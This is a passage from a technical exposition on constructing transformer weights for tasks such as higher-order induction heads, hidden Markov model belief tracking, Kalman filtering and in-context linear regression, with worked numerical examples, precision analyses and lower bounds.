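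Ekbote and colleagues put three weight matrices between the two attention layers, with a ReLU, a normalisation and a skip connection after each. An ordinary feed-forward layer has two matrices and one ReLU, so "two layers" counts only the attention layers. A small change avoids most of this extra machinery. For every k, the entry of the oldest symbol is above 2/3 and the others are below 1/3, so

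3·ReLU(z − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(z − 2/3)

is exactly 1 for the oldest symbol and 0 for the rest. One ordinary feed-forward layer can then compute u. The normalisation can move into the second attention layer, where it acts on the queries and keys, an option that Ekbote and colleagues also describe.

As a side effect of moving it, the score no longer includes the flag for incomplete histories, so an early position can be wrongly counted as a match. With k = 2, the second position of a sequence that begins with *a* has the key (1, 0), the same as a position after *aa*. Ekbote and colleagues explain that, in their two-head network, this bias vanishes as true matches accumulate. Padding the front with start symbols that have their own slot would remove the bias entirely.

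### How fast the codes crowd together

In the example, the true match scores 1 and the nearest wrong history 0.949. Suppose one position matches and 1,000 positions have that wrong history. To keep their combined weight below 1% of the match's, the logit scale c must satisfy

1,000 · e^(−0.0513c) ≤ 0.01,  so c ≥ 224

With separate slots for each symbol, every mismatch lowers the score by a full unit, and c = 11.5 is enough for any k. With the packed code, the scale has to grow quickly:

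| k | Gap between a match and the nearest wrong history | Logit scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.051 | 224 |
| 3 | 0.0035 | 3,330 |
| 4 | 0.00033 | 35,000 |
| 5 | 0.000035 | 332,000 |
| 8 | 0.000000047 | 248 million |

With a two-symbol alphabet, the hardest histories to tell apart are a string of a's and the same string with b as its newest symbol. The newest symbol has a weight of 1/C. The gap in the cosine shrinks with the square of that weight, so each extra symbol of history makes the gap about nine times smaller.

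Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, for any alphabet, the unit vectors of two different histories are at least 3⁻ᵏ apart. If the oldest symbol on which the histories disagree has weight 3ʲ before normalisation, all newer symbols together weigh less than half of that, so they cannot cancel the difference. The cosine between the two vectors is 1 minus half their squared distance, so it is at least 9⁻ᵏ/2 below 1. The proof splits the logit scale evenly between W_Q and W_K, so the entries of each matrix grow roughly like 3ᵏ.

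### Counting parameters

Ekbote and colleagues compare parameter counts for several constructions. For an alphabet of two symbols, sequences of length 128 and k = 3, their formulas give 5,325 parameters for the three-layer network and 3,975 for the two-layer one. The formula for the k-head network in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) gives about 337,700.

That last figure says more about the format than about the cost of using k heads. The network is a *disentangled* transformer, which appends each head's output to the vector instead of adding it, and its formula contains a factor of (S + T)², so it grows with the square of the sequence length. The paper proves that any attention-only transformer has an equivalent disentangled one with the same number of layers and heads. Counting the other constructions by the method that Ekbote and colleagues use gives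 a fairer comparison:

| Construction | Parameters, k = 3 | Parameters, k = 8 | Logit scale, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disentangled, k heads | 337,740 | 1,520,740 | – |
| Two layers, k heads, relative positions | 4,172 | 26,477 | 11.5 |
| One head per layer, doubling window | 3,211 | 27,885 | 11.5 |
| Three layers, packed code | 5,325 | 5,325 | 248 million |
| Two layers, packed code | 3,975 | 3,975 | 248 million |

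At k = 3, packing saves nothing over the doubling window. It pays off for longer histories, because its parameter count stays the same.

Nearly half of the 3,975 parameters are in position vectors, because the formula counts a vector of 15 numbers for each of the 128 lags. Only the vectors for lags 1 to k must be nonzero. Storing only those vectors reduces the total to 2,100 parameters for k = 3 and makes it independent of sequence length.

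### Why one layer is not enough

A one-layer network has nowhere to put the previous symbols before the comparison. Rajaraman and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. Suppose a one-layer transformer has H heads, vectors of length d and numbers with p bits, and its estimates are accurate to within 1/(3T) on every sequence of length T over three symbols. Then

2pH + dp + 2 ≥ T/3

With 16 bits, 8 heads and T = 100,000, the vectors need at least 2,068 entries. The theorem is about the conditional 3-gram, but the history in the proof has only two symbols, so the proof is about a conditional 2-gram by the paper's own definition.

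The proof uses a problem from communication complexity, the study of how many bits two people must exchange to compute something together. Alice and Bob each have a list of zeros and ones, and they want to know whether both have a 1 in the same place. No fixed procedure can always answer this if they exchange fewer bits than each list contains.

Suppose Alice has 1, 0, 1 and Bob has 0, 1, 1. They interleave their lists, put a 2 before each pair, and add 2, 1 at the end:

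2 1 0 2 0 1 2 1 1 2 1

The history is now 2, 1. It occurred twice before, once for each 1 in Alice's list, and was followed by Bob's entries in those places, 0 and 1. The estimated probability of a 1 is therefore 1/2. This probability is above zero exactly when both lists have a 1 in the same place.

Alice and Bob can compute this estimate by running the transformer together. For each head, Alice sends her share of the softmax denominator in p bits, and Bob sends back the total in another p bits. Alice then sends her part of the attention output, d numbers of p bits each. Bob adds his part, runs the rest of the network and tells Alice the answer. If the transformer were too small, they would have solved the problem with fewer bits than it requires.

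The bound covers any feed-forward layer, however large, because Bob can run that layer alone. The bound is less restrictive for wide layers. A single layer as wide as GPT-3's, with 96 heads and vectors of 12,288 numbers at 16 bits, satisfies the inequality for sequences up to about 599,000 symbols. The argument therefore doesn't rule out such a layer at those lengths, though it doesn't show that the layer can do the task. The required accuracy is also very strict, since 1/(3T) is about three in a million for T = 100,000.

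A similar bound applies to order 1. In the *induction heads task*, the network must find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol and return the symbol after it. For abacaba, the answer is b. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to solve this task. Two layers need only a fixed number of heads, a fixed vector length and a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the sequence length n. Yang and colleagues summarize the result as showing that a single layer fails if its size grows more slowly than n.

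*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) defines the *k-hop* induction task as repeating the lookup k times. In abacaba, the first hop leads from the last a to the b at position 6. The second hop finds the previous b, at position 2, and returns the a that follows it. The task is easy to confuse with matching k symbols, but each hop depends on the result of the one before, while a head can compare all k symbols of a history at once.

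### Limits on networks without normalisation

For attention-only transformers, Rajaraman and colleagues prove a lower bound that nearly matches the constructions with separate slots. If layer ℓ has H_ℓ heads and the last of L layers acts as an induction head of order k, then

(H₁ + 1)(H₂ + 1) … (H_(L−1) + 1) ≥ k − 1

In the mixed design, each layer with H heads multiplies the window length by H + 1, and the design works once the product of these factors reaches k + 1. For k = 100 and two layers, the bound requires at least 98 heads in the first layer, and the construction uses 100. With one head per layer, the bound requires at least eight layers, and the doubling construction uses eight.

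The proof assumes that attention in every layer except the last depends only on position, as it does in all of these constructions. Suppose there are two layers, with H heads in the first, and the two symbols are written as +1 and −1. Each first-layer head returns a fixed weighted sum of the symbols, so each position holds its own symbol and H such sums. The part of the final score that compares the current history x with an earlier history y then has the form Σ xᵢ Mᵢⱼ yⱼ. The matrix M has rank at most H + 1, where the rank is the number of independent comparisons the score can combine. Checking k symbols one by one would take rank k, and Rajaraman and colleagues prove that no matrix of rank k − 2 or less can always give the true match the highest score. Each further layer can multiply the rank by its number of heads plus one.

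This leaves several ways around the bound. Normalisation is nonlinear because it divides each code by its own length, so the packed code needs only one head per layer. The theorem also wouldn't cover a network whose attention in the early layers depends on the symbols. Finally, the bound applies to forming an induction head in the last layer, so it doesn't rule out an attention-only network that computes the conditional k-gram some other way.

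A construction's head count is only an upper limit on the number of heads a task needs. *Selective Induction Heads* (2025) gives a three-layer construction for choosing among causal structures in context, and finds that trained transformers restricted to one head can outperform it.

Much less is known about two-layer networks in general. *Every Bit Counts* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) cites only one unconditional lower bound for transformers with several layers and describes even two layers as apparently far beyond current techniques. So one layer is too few for long sequences unless it is very wide. Two layers are enough, but nobody has shown how small their vectors and numbers can be.

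### Where the bits go

Even a packed code needs more bits to store a longer history. Two symbols form 2ᵏ histories of length k. If each position stores its history in d numbers of p bits each, it can hold at most 2^(dp) different vectors, so dp must be at least k to give each history its own vector. For S symbols, dp must be at least k·log₂ S. Separate slots meet this requirement with many one-bit numbers, and the packed code meets it with a few numbers of many bits each.

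Chakrabarti and colleagues prove a much sharper result about precision for a single layer that checks whether two strings of bits are equal. With one head that returns a single number, the layer can compare strings of length 2p − 1 using p bits of precision but not p − 1, so strings of length 15, for example, require eight bits. The theorem applies to fixed-point numbers and a specially arranged input, and it assumes that the first string, read as a binary number, is never larger than the second.

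They also trained small one-layer transformers to compare strings and then reduced the precision. For strings of 100 bits, average accuracy over ten runs fell from 100% with 32-bit floating-point numbers to 94% with 8-bit integers, 71% with 6 bits and 59% with 4 bits, where guessing gives 50%. The standard deviations between runs were 12 to 21 percentage points at the lower precisions. By their lower bound, the 8-bit network is too small to be right on every input, but its 94% average shows that a network smaller than such a bound requires can still be fairly accurate on typical inputs.

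For the packed constructions, both Rajaraman and colleagues and Ekbote and colleagues say that a number of bits proportional to log T + k is enough for an error of order 1/T. Rajaraman and colleagues state this in a remark, without proof. Their theorem takes the logit scale to infinity and assumes exact arithmetic and a ReLU in place of the final softmax.

The log T part comes from the final average and affects every construction of this kind. If three positions match, each should get a weight of 1/3. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in language models, stores 1/3 as 0.33398. An estimate that should be 2/3 comes out as 0.66797, an error of about 1/770. Once T is well above 770, this error is larger than 1/T, even if all the scores are exact.

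The part that grows with k is specific to the packed code. For k = 4, the history aaaa has the unit vector (1, 0), and aaab has (0.99967, 0.02563). Rounding to bfloat16 turns 0.99967 into 1. So if the sequence ends in aaaa, positions after aaaa and aaab get exactly the same score, and no logit scale can separate them. The same tie appears by k = 5 in fp16, the other common 16-bit format, and by k = 9 with 32-bit numbers.

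Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, found the same weakness in an earlier construction that simulates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer. That construction also looks up positions by comparing unit vectors. With bfloat16, it confuses position 7 with position 6. With 32-bit numbers, the first such error occurs at position 61, and with 64-bit numbers, at position 7,875.

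Their own networks for the same task allow only −1, 0 and 1 in the residual stream. Dot products of queries and keys are then whole numbers, so different scores differ by at least 1. For 65,536 positions and queries of length 128, multiplying W_Q and W_K by about 13.3 each is enough. Softmax attention and rounding still cause small errors. An extra feed-forward layer after each attention layer removes them by rounding every entry to −1, 0 or 1. By their estimate, bfloat16 is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ positions. However, the number of layers and the vector length grow with the logarithm of the context length, and the rounding step doubles the number of layers.

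They tested whether trained models also gain more from size than from precision. They trained transformers to imitate a search algorithm that solves Sudoku puzzles by writing out its steps. A six-layer model did badly on the longest solutions, which ran up to 16,384 tokens. Switching from bfloat16 to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, but adding two layers fixed the problem. Training the six-layer model for longer partly helped. The result fits their theory, but it comes from one task with few repeated runs.

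The k-head and doubling constructions can use the same technique for everything except the final average, because their history slots contain only zeros and ones. For the doubling window, this requires heads that attend only to the earlier position, whereas the printed version averages the earlier and current positions and stores sums. With a packed code over two symbols, each entry can take 2ᵏ values, so the feed-forward layer that rounds it would have to grow in proportion.

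## Tracking the hidden state of a hidden Markov model

In a *hidden Markov model*, or HMM, the next symbol depends on a state that the observer does not see directly. The state changes from step to step with fixed transition probabilities, and each state emits symbols with its own probabilities. A Markov chain of order 1 is the special case in which every symbol reveals the state.

The best predictor tracks the *belief state*, the probability distribution over hidden states given the symbols so far. In *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs*, Hu, Liu and Jin (2024) construct a transformer that does this with a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length.

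### One matrix per symbol

One example is an HMM with two states and two symbols, a and b. The state stays the same with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2. State 1 emits a with probability 0.75 and b with probability 0.25, and state 2 does the reverse.

A new symbol x changes the belief in two steps. The transition probabilities carry the old belief forward, and then Bayes' rule multiplies each state's probability by its chance of emitting x. One matrix per symbol does both:

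Aₓ(s′, s) = P(s′ | s) · P(x | s′)

The *forward algorithm* applies the matrix for the latest symbol and divides by the total, so that the probabilities sum to 1 again:

bₜ = A_{xₜ} bₜ₋₁ / (sum of the entries of A_{xₜ} bₜ₋₁)

Multiplied by 20 to make the entries whole numbers, and with a semicolon between rows, the matrices are

A_a = [12 3; 1 4],  A_b = [4 1; 3 12]

The factor of 20 cancels in the division. Here is the algorithm on aaba, starting from equal probabilities:

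| Symbol | Before dividing | P(state 1) | P(state 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a | (15, 5) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| a | (195, 35) | 0.848 | 0.152 |
| b | (815, 1005) | 0.448 | 0.552 |
| a | (12795, 4835) | 0.726 | 0.274 |

One more transition and the emission probabilities turn the last belief into a prediction, which gives a a probability of 0.568.

As the middle column shows, we can leave the division until the end. The final belief is A_a A_b A_a A_a b₀ divided by the sum of its entries, with the latest symbol's matrix on the left.

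Tracking the hidden state is harder than counting because a matrix product, unlike a count, depends on order. State 1 has probability 0.382 after ab, for example, but 0.618 after ba.

Old symbols gradually lose their influence in this HMM, but in some other models they never do. Suppose an automaton has three states, a swaps states 1 and 2, and b moves every state down by one, with 1 going to 3. From state 1, ab leads back to 1 and ba leads to 3. Both moves are reversible, so the same symbols can never take two different states to the same state. Changing the first symbol after starting in state 1 therefore changes the state at every later step. Hu and colleagues turn such an automaton into an ordinary HMM by drawing the symbols at random and including each one in the hidden state.

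A recurrent network, which updates a stored vector after every symbol, can track an automaton like this exactly with a single layer by doing one multiplication per symbol in sequence. A transformer has to compute the whole product in a limited number of layers.

### Doubling the product

Matrix products allow any grouping as long as the order stays the same, so different positions can multiply different parts at the same time. In the construction of Hu and colleagues, each position starts with the matrix for its own symbol. In layer 1, it fetches the matrix one position back and multiplies the two. In layer 2, it fetches the product that ends two positions back, in layer 3 the one that ends four positions back, and so on. For aaba, two layers are enough:

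| Position | Symbol | Embedding | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | A_a | A_a | A_a |
| 2 | a | A_a | A_a A_a | A_a A_a |
| 3 | b | A_b | A_b A_a | A_b A_a A_a |
| 4 | a | A_a | A_a A_b | A_a A_b A_a A_a |

In numbers, layer 2 at position 4 computes

[57 48; 16 49] · [147 48; 16 19] = [9147 3648; 3136 1699]

Applied to (1, 1), this gives (12795, 4835), the same result as the forward algorithm. If the lag extends past the beginning of the sequence, the head attends to a start token that holds the identity matrix, so the multiplication changes nothing.

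The lags double, as they did for long histories in a Markov chain, but the vectors don't get longer, because a product of n × n matrices has n² entries no matter how many matrices are multiplied.

For n states and sequences of length T, the network has ⌈log₂ T⌉ layers, two heads per layer, vectors of length 2n² + 6 and feed-forward layers of width 4n³ + 2n². With four states and T = 1,024, that makes 10 layers, vectors of length 38 and a width of 288. The vector looks like this:

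| Number of slots | Contents |
|---|---|
| n² | Empty, except while a layer holds the fetched product |
| 3 | Always 0 |
| n² | The product so far |
| 3 | Sine and cosine of the position's angle, and a constant 1 |

In this architecture, each of the two heads writes to half of the vector. The construction uses only the first head, and the second writes zeros.

The feed-forward layer does the multiplication. The product of two n × n matrices involves n³ products of single numbers, and each takes four neurons. The neurons use GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Near zero, GeLU(x) + GeLU(−x) is close to 0.8x², so a network can square numbers, and it can multiply them because

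ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4

The other 2n² neurons erase the fetched copy to free its slots for the next layer.

The earlier product should be on the right because beliefs are column vectors in the paper's update rule. The printed proof puts it on the left, which would be correct for row vectors.

Hu and colleagues state the theorem for HMMs with a deterministic transition matrix and a known initial state. Taken literally, this case is trivial, because the state follows a fixed path whatever the symbols are. But the proof allows a different matrix for each symbol, so the theorem also covers the three-state automaton.

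### How errors spread

Each layer multiplies two products that both contain errors, and the proof bounds the growth in error at a factor of 8n per layer. With four states, this is 32 per layer and about 10¹⁵ over ten layers. Since there are log₂ T layers, the total growth is a power of the length T, here T⁵, and a number of bits proportional to log T can offset it. But to guarantee a final error of 1/1,024, the initial errors must be below 10⁻¹⁸, which is too small for ordinary 64-bit arithmetic.

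The attention has to be just as precise. At T = 1,024, the cosine scores of neighbouring positions can differ by as little as 3 × 10⁻⁷. The error analysis requires a gap of about 53 between their logits, so the logit scale has to be about 180 million. (The printed formula gives 9 billion.) A relative position encoding again avoids the problem, here by adding 106 to the logit at the wanted lag and 53 to the logit at the start token.

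An automaton doesn't need this precision, because all entries of its matrices are 0 or 1. The product of two entries is the AND of two bits, which one ReLU neuron computes exactly. Rounding after each attention step, as in the low-precision networks of the previous section, stops errors from accumulating. As with the doubling window, extra heads can then replace layers. With three working heads per layer, T = 1,024 takes five layers instead of ten, but each layer must multiply four matrices at once. That takes n⁵ neurons instead of n³, or 1,024 instead of 64 for four states.

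In an HMM with real uncertainty, the products shrink as the sequence gets longer. Each entry of the product is the probability of seeing the whole sequence and ending in a particular state, given the initial state. If each symbol has a probability of about a half, a sequence of 1,000 symbols has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. In 32-bit floating point, the entries round to zero after about 150 symbols, and the final division becomes 0/0.

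Hu and colleagues use a number of bits proportional to T and assume that all transition and emission probabilities stay above a fixed positive bound. A further feed-forward network with O(log T) layers does the division. It first multiplies the vector by a number large enough to make its total at least about 1. Then it compares the total with a series of decreasing thresholds and scales the vector down whenever the total exceeds a threshold, which brings the total close to 1. Finally, it divides by the total using the series 1/(1 − c) = 1 + c + c² + …, doubling the number of terms at each stage.

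Fewer bits may be enough. Only the ratios between the entries affect the final belief, which is why the example could drop the factor of 20. A builder could therefore rescale every product at each layer so that its entries sum to 1, though this would require some extra feed-forward layers. The lower bound on the probabilities would keep each divisor away from zero.

### Why constant depth is probably not enough

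If the width grows at most polynomially with T and the numbers have O(log T) bits, no fixed number of layers can track every HMM to within 1/poly(T) at every length, unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal. Hu and colleagues base this on a 2022 hardness result for automata by Bingbin Liu and others, which applies because automata are special cases of HMMs.

TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve if each gate can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length but limits each gate to two inputs. Circuits in TC⁰ can simulate a transformer of fixed depth. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking how a sequence of moves rearranges five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. So a fixed-depth transformer that tracked all such rearrangements would show that the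 two classes are equal.

Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, but such beliefs are weaker evidence than they were before late 2026, when AI systems settled several conjectures in complexity theory. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, covers the refutation of a hypothesis on which many hardness results depended. The blog's *Open No More* (2026) lists proofs that the unique games conjecture is true and that randomness adds no power to computation with logarithmic memory. None of these results settles whether TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. A proof in late November showed that the algebraic classes VP and VNP differ, but according to the blog's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), it provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes. The question therefore still appears to be open, and the barrier remains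 conditional.

Even if the conjecture holds, it rules out only a fixed depth and doesn't show that the depth has to grow as fast as log₂ T. It also concerns the hardest HMMs, in which the influence of early observations never fades.

### Models that forget

Noisy transitions make an HMM's current state depend less on its earlier states, and informative recent symbols leave less to learn from older ones. If either effect is strong enough, the last few symbols almost completely determine the belief about the current state, and a network can compute it approximately without the rest.

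In the two-state example, the effect of the initial belief fades quickly. Suppose two observers start with different beliefs and then see the same symbols. Each symbol reduces the difference between their log-odds for state 1 to at most 0.6 times its previous value. After ten symbols, their probabilities differ by less than 0.01, even if one observer was initially certain of state 1 and the other of state 2.

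An 11-gram model can therefore come close to the exact prediction. Four layers of the doubling construction do better because they cover the last 16 symbols, which brings the error in the belief below 0.0004 at every sequence length, apart from arithmetic errors.

Hao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers as Multi-task Learners*, prove a general version. Their condition, called *observability*, requires different beliefs to lead to different symbol probabilities. If two beliefs differ by some amount in total, the symbol distributions that they imply must differ by at least γ times as much. A window of length

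L = Θ(γ⁻⁴ log(d/ε))

then predicts the next symbol with an average error of at most ε, where d is the rank of the transition matrix. In the two-state example γ is 1/2. For ε = 0.01, the expression γ⁻⁴ ln(d/ε) is about 85 before the unknown constant, far more than the ten symbols of the direct calculation, which also makes use of the noisy transitions. For the three-state automaton γ is 0, because a symbol shows which move took place but nothing about the state, and no window is long enough.

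Hao and colleagues' transformer learns the window predictor in context, from n short example sequences, rather than storing the HMM. On the order of log L layers collect the window of length L, and T further layers fit the predictor (T is not the sequence length here). The fitting error falls like e^(−αT/(2L)), where α measures how evenly the examples cover the possible windows, so a longer window also needs more layers for the fitting. If there are more hidden states than possible symbols, one symbol cannot distinguish the states, so they use m symbols in a row. The error bound then includes the number of possible symbols raised to the power m.

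### Adding up the evidence from each symbol

A network with a single attention layer cannot multiply matrices one after another. A head adds up values, each of which depends on one position. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, derive a belief update that fits this form. It starts from π, the long-run distribution of the hidden state, and adds for each symbol the change that this symbol would cause on its own:

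rₜ = π + Σₛ [P(state at t | xₛ) − π],  with s running from 1 to t

In the two-state example, π is (0.5, 0.5), and a single *a* raises the probability of state 1 by 0.25. Each later transition multiplies this change by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the symbol *n* steps back contributes +0.25 · 0.6ⁿ if it is an *a* and −0.25 · 0.6ⁿ if it is a *b*. In general, the decay factors are the eigenvalues of the transition matrix other than 1, because the matrix scales particular differences from π by these values.

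ALiBi's steady geometric decay, which is so unsuitable for a previous-token head, is just what this formula needs. A slope of 0.51 multiplies the attention by 0.6 per step. One obstacle remains, because attention weights have to sum to 1, while the sum 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … grows with the length of the sequence. The equations of Piotrowski and colleagues have a simple solution in which the first position gets extra attention and a smaller value. For aaba, the head at position 4 computes:

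| Position | Symbol | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0.216 | 0.25 | 0.054 |
| 2 | a | 0.144 | 0.625 | 0.090 |
| 3 | b | 0.240 | −0.625 | −0.150 |
| 4 | a | 0.400 | 0.625 | 0.250 |

The contributions add up to 0.244, so the formula gives state 1 a probability of 0.744, compared with the exact value of 0.726. For aaaa, the formula gives 1.044, which is too large to be a probability, while the exact value is 0.889. The formula counts every symbol's evidence in full, even when earlier symbols have already made that state likely, so the feed-forward layer has to correct the result.

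Piotrowski and colleagues tested the formula on one-layer transformers trained to predict the output of Mess3, a family of HMMs with three states and three symbols. Each state emits its most likely symbol with probability α, and the HMM moves from its current state to each of the other two with probability x, so the decay factor is 1 − 3x. Each transformer used vectors of length 64 and was trained on about 15 million tokens.

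For α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, the formula predicts that attention is multiplied by 0.55 per step. The trained model's attention followed this prediction closely and hardly depended on the symbols. The value vectors for the three symbols pointed towards the corners of a triangle that represents the possible beliefs. The first position got more attention than the formula's decay alone predicts, and its value vector was correspondingly shorter, as in the table above. After the attention layer, the vectors for all possible inputs formed a fractal pattern that resembled the formula's, and after the feed-forward layer the pattern matched the exact beliefs.

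The decay is weaker evidence, because Piotrowski and colleagues noticed it before they worked out the rest. The case where x is above 1/3 is a better test. The decay factor is then negative, so a symbol's influence changes sign at every step. A single head cannot reproduce this with positive attention weights, but two heads can if one attends to even lags and the other to odd lags with opposite values. In the experiments, models with one head did worse in this range, and models with two heads learned to split the lags this way.

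The fit isn't perfect. The embeddings at the first two positions pointed in the opposite direction to the prediction, and Piotrowski and colleagues don't know why. The match after the attention layer gradually worsened for α outside the range 0.2 to 0.6, and they have no formula for what the feed-forward layer does. The update in their main text also mistakenly normalises each row of the symbol's matrix separately. For α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, this gives a state a probability of 0.52 after its most likely symbol, while the appendix version gives the correct 0.6.

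The formula also uses only the information each symbol provides on its own. Suppose a source repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the two bits differ. An observer who doesn't know where the groups of three begin learns nothing about the current state from a single earlier bit. The formula's corrections are therefore zero for every symbol except the latest, even though combinations of bits provide a great deal of information about the state.

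### The Kalman filter

For one classical type of model, adding up separate contributions is exact. If the hidden state is a list of real numbers, all the relationships are linear and all the noise is Gaussian, then the belief is a Gaussian distribution too. The *Kalman filter* computes its mean and its variance. Once the filter has settled down, each new measurement y changes the mean in the same linear way:

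mₜ = M mₜ₋₁ + K yₜ = K yₜ + M K yₜ₋₁ + M² K yₜ₋₂ + …

For a single number that drifts at random with a variance of 0.5 per step and is measured with a noise variance of 1, M and K are both 1/2. The estimate is then half the latest measurement, plus a quarter of the one before, plus an eighth of the one before that, and so on. An ALiBi head with a slope of ln 2 computes this average, apart from a difference at the start that soon becomes negligible.

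With several hidden numbers, M is a matrix, and a single decay rate is usually not enough. Gautam Goel and Peter Bartlett gave a more general construction in *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?* (2024). They show that softmax attention can exactly compute a Gaussian kernel smoother, a weighted average that favours points close to a given one. They prove that this smoother can approximate the Kalman filter for any observable linear system with fixed coefficients, and that the error stays below a fixed bound however long the filter runs.

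### Weights that depend on earlier symbols

The exact belief in any HMM is also a sum over the symbols, if each symbol's weight can depend on the symbols before it. In the two-state example, the third symbol moves the probability of state 1 up or down by 0.216 after aa, but by 0.246 after ab. The constrained update uses 0.25 in both cases.

Chang and Mehta (2025), in *Dual Filter*, derive these weights for HMMs in general. They look for the weights that minimise the mean squared error of the prediction, and prove that this is equivalent to an optimal control problem, which is solved backwards from the end of the sequence. The optimal weight at each step depends on the belief at that step, which is what the filter is supposed to compute. They therefore define a map that takes a guess for the belief at every position, computes the weights from these guesses and returns a new belief for every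 position. The true beliefs are a fixed point of this map, meaning that the map leaves them unchanged.

The map takes and returns one vector per position, as a transformer layer does. The iterative version of the algorithm starts with a belief at each position based only on the symbol there, then applies the map repeatedly, correcting any results that are not valid probabilities. The true beliefs are a fixed point of the map, but this alone doesn't guarantee that the iteration reaches them. A second version avoids this problem by computing the beliefs in order, with one backward pass for each position. The computation per pass grows with the square of the number of states and linearly with sequence length, but doesn't depend on vocabulary size.

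Despite the resemblance, the dual filter doesn't provide weights for a transformer, and Chang and Mehta say they don't aim to model one. Each of its layers includes a calculation that runs backwards through the sequence one position at a time, whereas an attention layer handles all positions in parallel. The dual filter therefore doesn't get around the barrier to constant depth.

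## Regression, Potts models and Bayesian networks

The positions of a transformer can hold the data points of a regression or the sites of a protein, as well as successive symbols from a chain, and a builder can choose the weights in the same way.

### One gradient step in one head

The input for in-context regression is a list of example pairs (x, y) followed by a new x, and the network predicts the missing y. As with the in-context estimators for Markov chains, the weights contain a fitting procedure but no fitted values.

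von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, build a head that fits a linear model Wx with one step of gradient descent. The quantity to minimise is the squared error

L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖W xᵢ − yᵢ‖²

and a step of size η changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (W xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

If W starts at 0, the prediction for a new input x after one step is

ΔW x = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

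This looks like attention without the softmax. The dot product xᵢ · x compares a key with a query, and yᵢ is the value. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore use *linear attention*, which omits the softmax. Each example is one token (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the test token is (x, 0).

| Matrix | Entries | Job |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q and W_K | Identity on the x slots, 0 elsewhere | Copy x |
| W_V | W₀ from the x slots to the y slots, −1 from y to y | Computes the error W₀x − y |
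| Output projection | η/N times the identity | Scales the sum |

Take the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (−1, −2), with η = 0.5, W₀ = 0 and a test input of 3:

| Point | Value | Score | Value × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −2 | 3 | −6 |
| (2, 4) | −4 | 6 | −24 |
| (−1, −2) | 2 | −3 | −6 |

The products sum to −36, and multiplying by 0.5/3 gives −6. The output layer flips the sign, so the prediction is 6, which corresponds to a slope of 2.

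The reversed sign is useful because the head updates the examples too. It replaces each y with the remaining error, y − ΔWx, which is 0 for all three points here. If errors remain, a second identical layer takes another step to reduce them. With η = 0.25, the slope is 1 after one layer, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three. From the second layer on, a mask has to keep the test token out of the sum, because its y slot is no longer zero.

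A softmax head with the same scores and the y's as values would return 3.90. Its output cannot exceed 4, the largest y among the examples, whatever the scores, because softmax weights are positive and sum to 1. Linear attention weights can be negative, and the third point's weight here is −3 before scaling.

The single step reaches the exact slope only because 0.5 happens to suit these inputs. If both coordinates of every point are doubled, the true slope is still 2, but the same weights return 8. The weights also depend on the number of examples. If a network built for three examples receives each one twice, it adds up six terms but still divides by three, and returns a slope of 4.

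### How closely trained weights match

von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on random regression problems with ten inputs and ten noiseless examples each. They compared it with the construction, using the step size that worked best on 10,000 problems. The two had the same loss and made nearly the same predictions.

The trained weights also looked like the constructed ones once von Oswald and colleagues had removed an arbitrary scale factor. This factor exists because the output depends only on two matrix products, W_KᵀW_Q and the output projection times W_V, and one can be multiplied by a number and the other divided by it without changing the output. Averaging the trained and constructed weights gave a network with the same loss. When the inputs came from a wider range than in training, the errors of the trained layer and the construction rose together.

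This is unusually direct evidence that training found a particular construction, but the setting allows few alternatives. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that one layer of linear self-attention cannot do better than one gradient step.

Trained networks with several layers match plain gradient descent less closely, and they outperform the same number of gradient steps. A variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++ describes them better. At each layer, it also multiplies the inputs by I − γXXᵀ, where the columns of X are the inputs. This shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most, so that one step size suits all directions better. If XXᵀ has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and γ is 0.1, the eigenvalues become 1.44 and 0.81, and their ratio falls from 4 to about 1.8. To match a five-layer network, GD++ needs a separate η and γ for each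 layer, ten fitted numbers in all. Even with the simple rescaling, averaging the trained and constructed weights now reduced accuracy.

The construction assumes that x and y arrive in the same token. If they arrive in alternating tokens, another layer has to join them first. Von Oswald and colleagues show that one attention layer can do this by copying each y into the token before it. Under a causal mask, the y token would instead have to copy the x before it, as a previous-token head does. A trained two-layer network matched one gradient step in this format, not two. Its first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token shortly before the loss dropped, as expected if it had learned to copy.

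### Ridge regression

Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the sum of squared errors, which pulls the weights towards zero. The solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

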